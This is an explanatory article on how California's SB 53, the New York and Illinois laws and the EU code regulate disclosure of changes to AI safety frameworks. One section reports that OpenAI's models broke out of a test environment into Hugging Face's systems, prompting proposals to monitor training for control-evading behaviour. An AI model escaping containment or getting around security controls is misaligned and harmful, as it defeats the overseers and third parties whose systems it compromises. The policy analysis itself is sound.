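# Disclosure and notice requirements for changes to frontier AI safety frameworks and model specifications

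## What the documents are, and how notice differs from authorization

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish rules for their own conduct. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from those models, such as help with making a biological weapon. A model specification describes how the developer intends a model to behave, including whose instructions it should follow, what it should refuse, and what tone it should take. California law calls a safety framework a "frontier AI framework". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The best-known model specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

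A frontier AI company writes the safety rules it has to follow, and it can change them. California law, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and the companies' own policies all contain provisions on how companies must disclose such changes.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so. These figures come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the twelve texts by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

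Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise, which Anthropic (2026) calls an if-then commitment. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold), tests its models for that ability, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. Some safeguards hinder misuse, such as filters that block answers about weapons. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Many frameworks also include conditions for halting release or development if the safeguards are not ready. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine have such a condition for release and eight have one for development. All twelve have some passage on updating the document.

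OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, ties safeguards to two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, High means that the model can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. Critical means that it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. A group of internal safety leaders then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The Critical threshold became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*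 (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

Frameworks vary considerably in precision. In the versions METR compared, xAI, the maker of Grok, said it would release a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind asked whether its safeguards had reduced the risk "to an acceptable level". A developer can loosen a framework by changing a number. It can also interpret a vague phrase more generously without changing the text, so there is no edit to announce.

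An invented clause, much shorter than the real ones, has all the main parts:

> If our tests show that a model can effectively help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards in section 4 are not in place, we will pause development of the model until they are.

Some developers now keep two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California law and the EU code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. The newer document has its own chapter on updates and approval. Anthropic also uses a separate compliance framework to meet legal requirements. A legal duty to announce changes may therefore apply to the compliance document but not to the one that contains the better-known promises.

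### Model specifications

A model specification has to settle what happens when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this with a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule in the spec has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level in a conflict. Hard rules, most of them prohibitions, are at the top. Neither developers nor users can override them, so a user who asks for help with a bomb should get a refusal. Defaults rank lower and describe how the model behaves when nobody has asked for anything else. Some, such as tone and style, can shift with the context, while others, such as truthfulness, give way only to an explicit instruction. The spec also includes short examples of good and bad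 answers to show how rules apply in hard cases.

An invented clause might read:

> By default, the assistant declines to write graphic violence. A business customer may lift this limit for a fiction-writing product, but no customer or user may lift the ban on instructions for making explosives.

The Model Spec also contains commitments about OpenAI's own conduct. For example, OpenAI promises never to use the hidden standing instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Deleting that promise would withdraw a commitment to the public, unlike a change to the model's tone.

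A model's behavior can differ from its specification. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for a point up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow it. Training may lag behind an edit or teach the model something else. Someone who reads about a change to a specification therefore learns what the developer intends, but has to test the model to find out how it behaves. OpenAI has released a set of evaluations for this purpose.

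Topics can also move between the two documents. In April 2025, OpenAI removed AI persuasion risk from its Preparedness Framework and assigned it partly to the Model Spec. A rule that applies only to changes in safety frameworks would cover that removal, but not later edits to the rules that now govern persuasion.

### Why developers revise them

Companies change these documents partly in response to new evidence. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. New capabilities also prompt changes. In September 2023 language models were essentially chat programs. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, and OpenAI has added rules on autonomous agents to its Model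 Spec.

Many of the smaller edits clarify ambiguous wording. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined a threshold in terms of AI compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could refer to the growth of AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Readers of the published policy pointed out the ambiguity, and Anthropic (2026) settled on the first meaning in version 3.1 about five weeks later.

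Competition is the most contentious reason. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic argued in its 2026 rewrite that if careful developers pause while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument may be right, but the developer making it gains commercially from the looser rule and also judges whether the argument holds in its own case.

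Many revisions make these documents stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind of capability level to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), and Anthropic gave a body of trustees the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. A drawback of rules on changes is that they generally apply to such improvements too.

### The five parts of a change rule

Any rule about changing these documents, whether a legislature or the company wrote it, has to settle five things:

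1. What triggers it. The trigger may be any edit or only an important one. California's is a "material modification", a change important enough to require publication and a justification.
2. Who must receive the news: the public, a regulator, the staff, the board.
3. When they must receive it. Prior notice has to come before the change takes effect. After-the-fact notice may come once the change is already in force, as under California's 30-day limit.
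4. What reasons the developer owes. It may owe none. It may owe a changelog, a dated and versioned list of what changed, which under the EU code must also say why. Or it may owe a justification, the developer's stated reasons for the change.
5. What happens if the developer breaks the rule: a fine, a lawsuit, or nothing beyond bad publicity.

A weakness in one part of a notice rule can make the rest ineffective. A short deadline and a heavy fine achieve little if the developer alone decides which changes are material, because the deadline never starts for a deletion that the developer regards as a clarification. Even honest people can find it hard to tell a clarification from a material change. Anthropic described version 3.1 as mostly clarification, with no significant change to the substance, but the same changelog entry said that one of the edits "involves some substantive changes".

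### Deleting a promise to pause

Suppose the developer with the invented framework deletes its pause clause when it has a model close to the threshold and its safeguards are months away from being ready. What outsiders can know and do depends on which procedure the developer must follow.

Under a duty of notice, people learn that the developer has removed the promise, but not why. A changelog lets them see the change quickly; if the developer posts only the new text, they need a saved copy of the old one to compare. Customers can then leave, employees can protest, journalists can ask questions and legislators can call hearings. With prior notice, they can do this while the promise still binds the developer. With notice after the fact, the developer may have already trained the model past the threshold before anyone outside hears of the deletion.

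A duty of justification gives researchers and critics a claim to check, although the deletion of the pause clause stands even if the reason is poor. If the developer writes that a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, researchers can test the rival's model. If the rival later adds safeguards, critics can ask why the developer has not restored the clause. A developer that writes only that it has "updated its approach in light of experience" gives them almost nothing to check, so the value of this duty depends on how specific the reasons must be.

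Consultation requires the developer to show a draft to certain people, perhaps outside experts or a regulator, and hear their objections before deciding. These people may see material that the public cannot, such as test results and the timetable for the safeguards, and they may persuade the developer to compromise, for example with a shorter exemption or a pause above a higher threshold. The developer can still go ahead if they all object, and the public learns of the objections only if somebody publishes them.

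Authorization means that the deletion takes effect only if a designated person or body, other than its author, approves it. If the approver refuses, the developer is still bound by its commitment to pause. Critics can take their case to the approver instead of having to persuade the developer, and afterwards they know who shares responsibility for the decision. But they may know less than they would under a notice rule, because an approver can work in private.

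Approval by a board of directors is authorization inside the company, since the board is a separate body from the chief executive who proposes a change. But the board is responsible for the same company and its finances, so to outsiders the developer is still changing its own rules. "Confirmation", a term in the EU code, is weaker than internal or external authorization because it means only that the developer itself has formally adopted a framework or an update.

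In practice, rules combine these procedures. Under a single clause of Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The clause does not require Anthropic to give reasons for the changes, although the company has regularly done so.

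The invented deletion resembles a real revision of that policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were missing. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general commitment with narrower ones. It now promises delay in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Anthropic published its reasons the day the change took effect.

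Can publishing a change with reasons substitute for having it approved? One of OpenAI's arguments for written rules is that they "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argued that greater transparency can advance accountability in an industry that discloses little, though they paired disclosure with independent verification of companies' claims. Approval also has drawbacks. An approver who is slow or poorly informed can keep a bad rule in force. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it said that the most accurate tests changed too often for board approval to be practical.

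A duty to publish and explain changes does not stop a developer that is willing to accept criticism. It can prevent a bad change only if the prospect of criticism deters the developer beforehand. That deterrence is hard to measure because changelogs don't record deletions that a company considered but did not make.

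## State laws: California's duty to publish and justify, and the New York and Illinois versions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish and justify important changes to it. The act does not require outside approval for a change, and it allows the company to announce the change up to 30 days after making it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

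The act is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and undergo outside audits before releasing it, and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom vetoed it and convened the expert group that wrote the California report on frontier AI policy. *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the new bill as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans.

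*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind this choice. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose evidence that officials can check and that can inform later laws. A record of changes serves that purpose even if each entry arrives a month late, but the delay matters much more if the public is meant to be able to object before a change has consequences.

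### Who must have a framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) classifies developers by computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework, so only they must disclose changes to one. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report on each new model they release.

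By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The July 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation, but the final act leaves any change to the Legislature.

A framework under the act covers catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore rewrite its rules on privacy or political bias without triggering the duty to publish and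 justify. The act has no separate provision on model specifications.

The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This leaves it somewhat unclear which documents count when a company keeps two, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The company may argue that only its compliance document is the framework. But its older policy also contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that it meets the definition too.

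### Writing, following and updating the framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the duties. Under subdivision (a), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the safeguards it bases on test results, the role of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

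For each topic, the developer must describe how it "approaches" the matter, which lets it decide largely for itself how much detail to give. The July bill required a description "in specific detail". Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the act. The level of detail also affects how often a framework changes, because a developer rarely needs to amend a vague one.

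But the final act is stricter than the July bill about following the framework. According to the committee's summary, the July bill required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. The final act adds the words "comply with" and makes a developer's failure to comply with its own framework a violation that carries a penalty. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal obligation when a developer puts it in its framework.

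Clause (a)(6) applies this to the rules for changing the framework. The framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The developer chooses those criteria, and the word "any" seems to allow it to have none. But it must follow any procedure it writes down. Suppose a framework requires the board to approve every change and the company to publish the new text before it takes effect. If the chief executive loosens a threshold without asking the board and publishes the change three weeks later, the company meets the act's 30-day deadline but still breaks the act by ignoring its own procedure.

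Anthropic's published policy has a similar clause. The clause would bind the company under SB 53 only if it is part of the framework that the act recognizes, so the problem of the two documents applies here too. A developer may also delete its amendment procedure if it follows that procedure to do so.

Clause (b)(1) requires a yearly review of the framework and an update "as appropriate". A developer may conclude that nothing needs changing, and it does not have to publish that conclusion or the reasons for it.

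Clause (b)(2) requires a developer that makes a material modification to publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". The act does not specify whether the 30 days run from the day the developer adopts the change or the day it takes effect. The act's verb, "makes", suggests adoption. On that reading, if a board votes on 1 March for a change that takes effect on 1 June, the company must publish by the end of March, which gives the public two months' notice. If the 30 days run from the day the change takes effect, the company could wait until the end of June to publish.

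### What counts as a material modification

SB 53 does not define "material modification". One of its definitions uses the phrase, but only about changes to models. It counts the computing power that a developer spends on fine-tuning and "other material modifications" towards the 10^26 operations. This does not help a reader decide whether a rewritten safety threshold is material.

Without a definition of "material", the developer first decides whether a change qualifies and finds out later whether the Attorney General disagrees. A court would probably start from the word's ordinary meaning. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. By analogy, a framework change would be material if it would matter to a reasonable person who relies on the framework to judge how the company handles catastrophic risk.

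The Attorney General has two arguments for reading "material" broadly. First, the act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its main purpose is disclosure. Second, the act lets developers explain in their frameworks how they determine when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, but it gives them no such role in deciding which framework changes are material. The Attorney General can therefore argue that a company's own classification of a change is not conclusive.

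Deleting a promise to pause or raising a capability threshold would be material under almost any test, unlike correcting a spelling mistake. Changes such as replacing "we will" with "we aim to", or lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, are harder to classify. A developer could also weaken a commitment considerably through ten small edits over a year, none of them material alone. The act has no rule for assessing such edits together, and it does not exempt changes that make a framework stricter.

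A developer must still publish immaterial edits on its website, because subdivision (a) requires it to publish the framework that applies to its models. But the act sets no deadline for publishing these edits and does not require the developer to give reasons for them. A reader who notices an edit can challenge the developer's decision to classify it as immaterial, but the act does not require the developer to keep old versions online or publish a changelog.

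### Reasons and redactions

The act also sets no standard for the justification. The developer need not present evidence, describe the alternatives it considered, or estimate how the change affects risk. The Attorney General could argue that a single empty sentence is not a justification, since the penalty clause refers to failure to publish "a compliant document". But a court would find little guidance in the text for judging justifications that fall between an empty sentence and a reasoned argument.

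A developer's justification for a change will usually contain statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and the act bans false or misleading statements on both. If a company writes that a safeguard no longer reduces risk when its own tests show that it does, the company may be liable for the statement even though the change itself was lawful.

Subdivision (f) also allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers might therefore learn that a company has changed a biological threshold without learning the old or new value. This may be justified,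 since a precise threshold can help an attacker. But the act does not require the company to send the full text to a regulator, so the redacted part may go unexamined unless the Attorney General investigates.

### False statements, penalties and enforcement

Subdivision (e) forbids a large frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its implementation of and compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still violate the act.

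The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The act does not specify whether a company that publishes a change 60 days late has committed one violation or several. The penalty clause also does not let a court reverse the change, although the act preserves remedies under other laws.

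Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). So a customer who chose a model because of a promise in the framework cannot claim damages under SB 53 when the developer abandons the promise.

Violations may be harder to detect than to punish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues view the act more favourably. They say it gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, but that California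 needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. On framework changes, the critics' view is closer to the act's text. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments, but no agency has the task of reviewing a modified framework or its justification.

Whistleblower protections partly fill the gap, since employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may be the first to notice that their company is following a framework it has not published. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the Attorney General that it has violated the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

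### A change on day 0, a release on day 10, publication on day 30

Suppose a developer's published framework promises that outside experts will test a model's safeguards before release if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has such a model ready, and the outside test would take two months. The company amends the framework so that an internal test is enough.

| Day | What the developer does | What the public can see |
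|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adopts the new framework without announcing it | The old framework, with the promise of an outside test |
| 10 | Releases the model after an internal test | The old framework and a transparency report on the model |
| 30 | Publishes the new framework and a justification | The new rule and the reasons for it, with the model already in use for 20 days |

The company has met the 30-day deadline. Whether the release on day 10 was lawful depends on which text the company had to comply with that day.

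The wording of the act favours the view that the new text applies before it is published. Clause (b)(2) gives the developer time to publish a modification it has already made, and no provision suspends the modification in the meantime. The same section requires the transparency report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the drafters required early publication for those reports but not for framework modifications. On this reading, the company complied with its framework on day 10.

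There is also a case for applying the old text. Subdivision (a) requires the developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and appears to mean the same document for both duties. A company that follows an unpublished text is not following the framework on its website. The Legislature's findings call for "timely and accurate information" for the government and the public, and the instruction to construe the act liberally supports a reading that serves this goal. The 30-day clause would still serve to limit how long a company could withhold an adopted text. On this reading, the release without an outside test violated the act.

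The argument from SB 53's wording seems stronger, but the law doesn't explicitly settle the question. A cautious developer would follow the stricter of the two versions until it publishes the change. The question rarely matters when a change only tightens the rules, because a company that follows the new version will normally comply with the old one too.

The transparency report would give readers some clues on day 10. It must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to meet the framework's requirements. Someone who compared the report with the old framework would notice that no outside expert had tested the safeguards. They could suspect either a breach or an unannounced change, but the company does not have to say which it was or which version of the framework it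 used.

Other changes would not appear in the transparency report. If the company had raised the threshold, the report might state only that the model is below it, and readers would assume the old threshold still applied. If the company had deleted a promise to pause training, it would publish no transparency report until it released a model, since the duty applies to models that it makes available to third parties. It would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, but the public would have no access to that summary.

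The company's statements about compliance could create a separate problem. Suppose its report says, "We tested this model in compliance with our frontier AI framework." If the new text governs, the sentence is literally true, but readers can find only the old framework and will conclude from it that outside experts tested the safeguards. The Attorney General could rely on the act's ban on misleading statements, which applies even if they are not false. The company could answer that it acted in good faith on a plausible interpretation and always intended to publish within the deadline. But it would have trouble showing that the sentence was reasonable if its staff knew how the public would read it. Adding "as amended on" and the date would have avoided the problem.

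Leaving the old framework online for up to 30 days after a change is easier to defend. This also gives readers a wrong impression, but the act expressly allows the company that long to replace it.

By day 30 the company must publish the modified text and its reasons, but it does not have to publish the date it adopted the change. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it met the 30-day deadline. They may also be unable to tell whether the company changed the rule before the release, or broke the old rule and amended the framework afterwards. Board minutes and internal emails would show both, and the Attorney General might obtain them in an investigation.

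Critics can now object to the internal test and ask the company to commission an outside one. The company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recover weights that people have downloaded.

### A legal duty that the developer can rewrite

SB 53 requires a developer to follow a safety framework that the developer itself writes and may rewrite, whereas in most regulation a legislature or an agency sets the rule. If the developer commits to outside testing in its framework, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping the test. Once it deletes that commitment, skipping the test no longer breaches the framework. The developer can therefore change its own legal duty without asking the Legislature, the Attorney General or a court.

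An amended framework must still cover all ten topics, and the developer must justify any material change and not mislead the public about it. The developer also cannot plausibly cure an earlier breach by amending the framework, because nothing in the act makes amendments retroactive. A company that skipped a required test in May remains liable if it deletes the requirement in June, provided someone can establish the dates. But the act sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, so a developer can make its obligations much weaker as long as it describes them.

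The penalty may even encourage companies to promise less. Before SB 53, a company that broke an ambitious promise risked its reputation, and now it also risks a lawsuit. It can lower that risk by complying more carefully or by promising less. The duty to justify changes makes dropping a promise more embarrassing, especially a well-known one, but it doesn't affect promises that a company never makes because its lawyers advise against them.

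Defenders of the act can reply that fixed rules would become outdated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If companies needed a new statute to replace an obsolete test, they might have to run the old one for years. This is a good argument for letting companies revise their frameworks, but it does not explain why they need 30 days to publish a text they already have and presumably can justify.

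### New York and Illinois

The states have converged on modest laws of this type. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that the more demanding bills failed while measures that mirror industry practice became law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a June 2026 legislative update, describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms of the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. Where the wording matches, the problems with SB 53's rule on changes will also arise in New York and Illinois.

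New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to register with the state. Officials can use the register to see which companies to monitor, whereas in California they have to work out who is covered from revenue and computing power. Registration does not mean that the state has approved a company's framework.

Illinois enacted SB 315, a law based on California's and New York's, in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). MultiState reports that it adds a mandatory independent audit for large frontier developers, which advocates had sought in California and New York without success. The audits are yearly and begin in 2028. In July 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual third-party audits of whether developers comply with their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry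 time to grow, but the final act has no such requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law.

In the 30-day example, an auditor with access to internal records could establish when the company adopted the new text, which version it applied on day 10 and whether it published on time. But an annual audit may come many months after the release. And if the auditor checks only whether the company complied with its own framework, a developer that followed the required procedure to weaken its framework will pass.

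### Requests and proposals to amend SB 53

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after disclosing that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes its request that the act "be amended to expand safeguards". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get around other organizations' security controls and compromise confidential information. It also wanted cybersecurity duties to cover the whole development cycle.

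Press reports disagreed about how much of a reversal this was. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed. Diario TI called the shift a change of emphasis, noting that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about fragmented regulation but did not name the bill.

The rules on framework changes appear in neither account of the request, but the request could still affect them indirectly. Today, a developer can remove a promise to monitor during training by editing its framework, if the promise appears only there. It could no longer remove the monitoring this way if a statute required it.

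California then turned to outside verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) describes the laws as creating a system to certify independent organizations that review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies, and as setting independence and transparency standards for AI auditors. Two months later the governor's office presented mandatory third-party oversight as a new proposal, which suggests that the September laws set rules for reviewers but don't require every frontier developer to hire one.

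*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that proposal on 18 November as part of a larger set of recommendations. The most important one for framework changes is that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would also undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. A developer could still rewrite its framework and would control any commitments above the state's minimum, but it could not lower its legal duties below that minimum.

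CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the other recommendations, including emergency shutdown powers, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for reporting critical incidents. None of the listed recommendations would change the 30-day deadline for framework modifications or define "material". Protecting contractors would help detect violations, since outside evaluators may know which version of a framework a company applied.

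In late November, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. The Legislature was due to return on 7 December. Shortly before then, Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of the plan was yet law and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through.

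### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for national AI standards. It also instructed the U.S. attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" for Washington to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same.

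The order does not repeal SB 53. The act provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Wiblin argues that preemption would take an act of Congress, which he considered unlikely in the near term, and that a court challenge is the greater danger. KPMG also treats a challenge or preemption as possible, and adds that it is unclear whether the option to defer to federal rules would reduce the risk. In SB 53, that option covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, for which the Office of Emergency Services may accept an equivalent federal standard in place of California's rules. A developer that used the option would still have to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

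## The EU code of practice: a changelog and a five-day notice to the regulator

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to explain every update to their safety frameworks, not only the material ones, and to give a regulator the full text within five business days. It guarantees the public much less disclosure than California law does. The code also specifies what a framework must contain, so a developer may not weaken its framework below those requirements even with full notice, though no outside body has to approve an update.

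### The AI Act, the code and its signatories

The legal duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely across the EU). Article 55 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website) requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not mention safety frameworks or changes to them.

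Those rules are in the code's Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the broad duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the act, though following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard is a formal technical standard that would offer more certainty by giving providers a presumption of compliance.

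Signing the code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. A provider that has not signed must still comply with Article 55 but can do so by other adequate means, so it has no direct duty to write a changelog or notify anyone of an update.

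The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. Their obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

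### How a signatory updates its framework

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe its update process, including how the company will determine that an updated version is "confirmed". The glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has received the "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". Those procedures are the company's own, so one signatory may require a board vote and another may let a single executive sign.

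The code encourages some separation of roles. Under Measure 8.1, a company can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by, among other things, assigning oversight of risk management to a board committee or another suitable independent body. The measure does not require that body to approve framework updates.

A company must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and also within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class. Since the AI Office gets access within five business days of confirmation, it should have the first version about a week before the release. The code sets no such interval for updates, so a company may confirm one even on the day of a release.

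Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update the framework "as appropriate" to keep it current and at least state-of-the-art. Each update must have a version number, a date, and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Unlike California's law, the measure applies to "any update", so a company cannot avoid giving reasons by classifying a change as immaterial. The date, which California does not require, lets the AI Office check whether the company changed a rule before releasing a model and whether it met the deadline for notice.

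As in California, the reasons need not meet any minimum standard, but the AI Office can ask the company to explain them.

The same measure requires regular assessments of the framework. A signatory must carry one out every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The code gives three examples:

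- The company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make the risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risks are unacceptable.
- The risks themselves have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has developed new capabilities.

The assessment covers the framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it. For adequacy, the company assesses whether the framework suits its models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it must record every instance in which it did not follow the framework, with the reasons, and set out a remediation plan if this could happen again. If the assessment shows that the framework needs an update, the company must make it without undue delay.

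These assessments could reveal a lot about why frameworks change. If a company repeatedly missed a testing deadline and then abolished it, the company would have a record of both. But the notice requirement in Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office would have to ask for the assessment. Measure 10.1 requires companies to be able to produce records of their key decisions on request.

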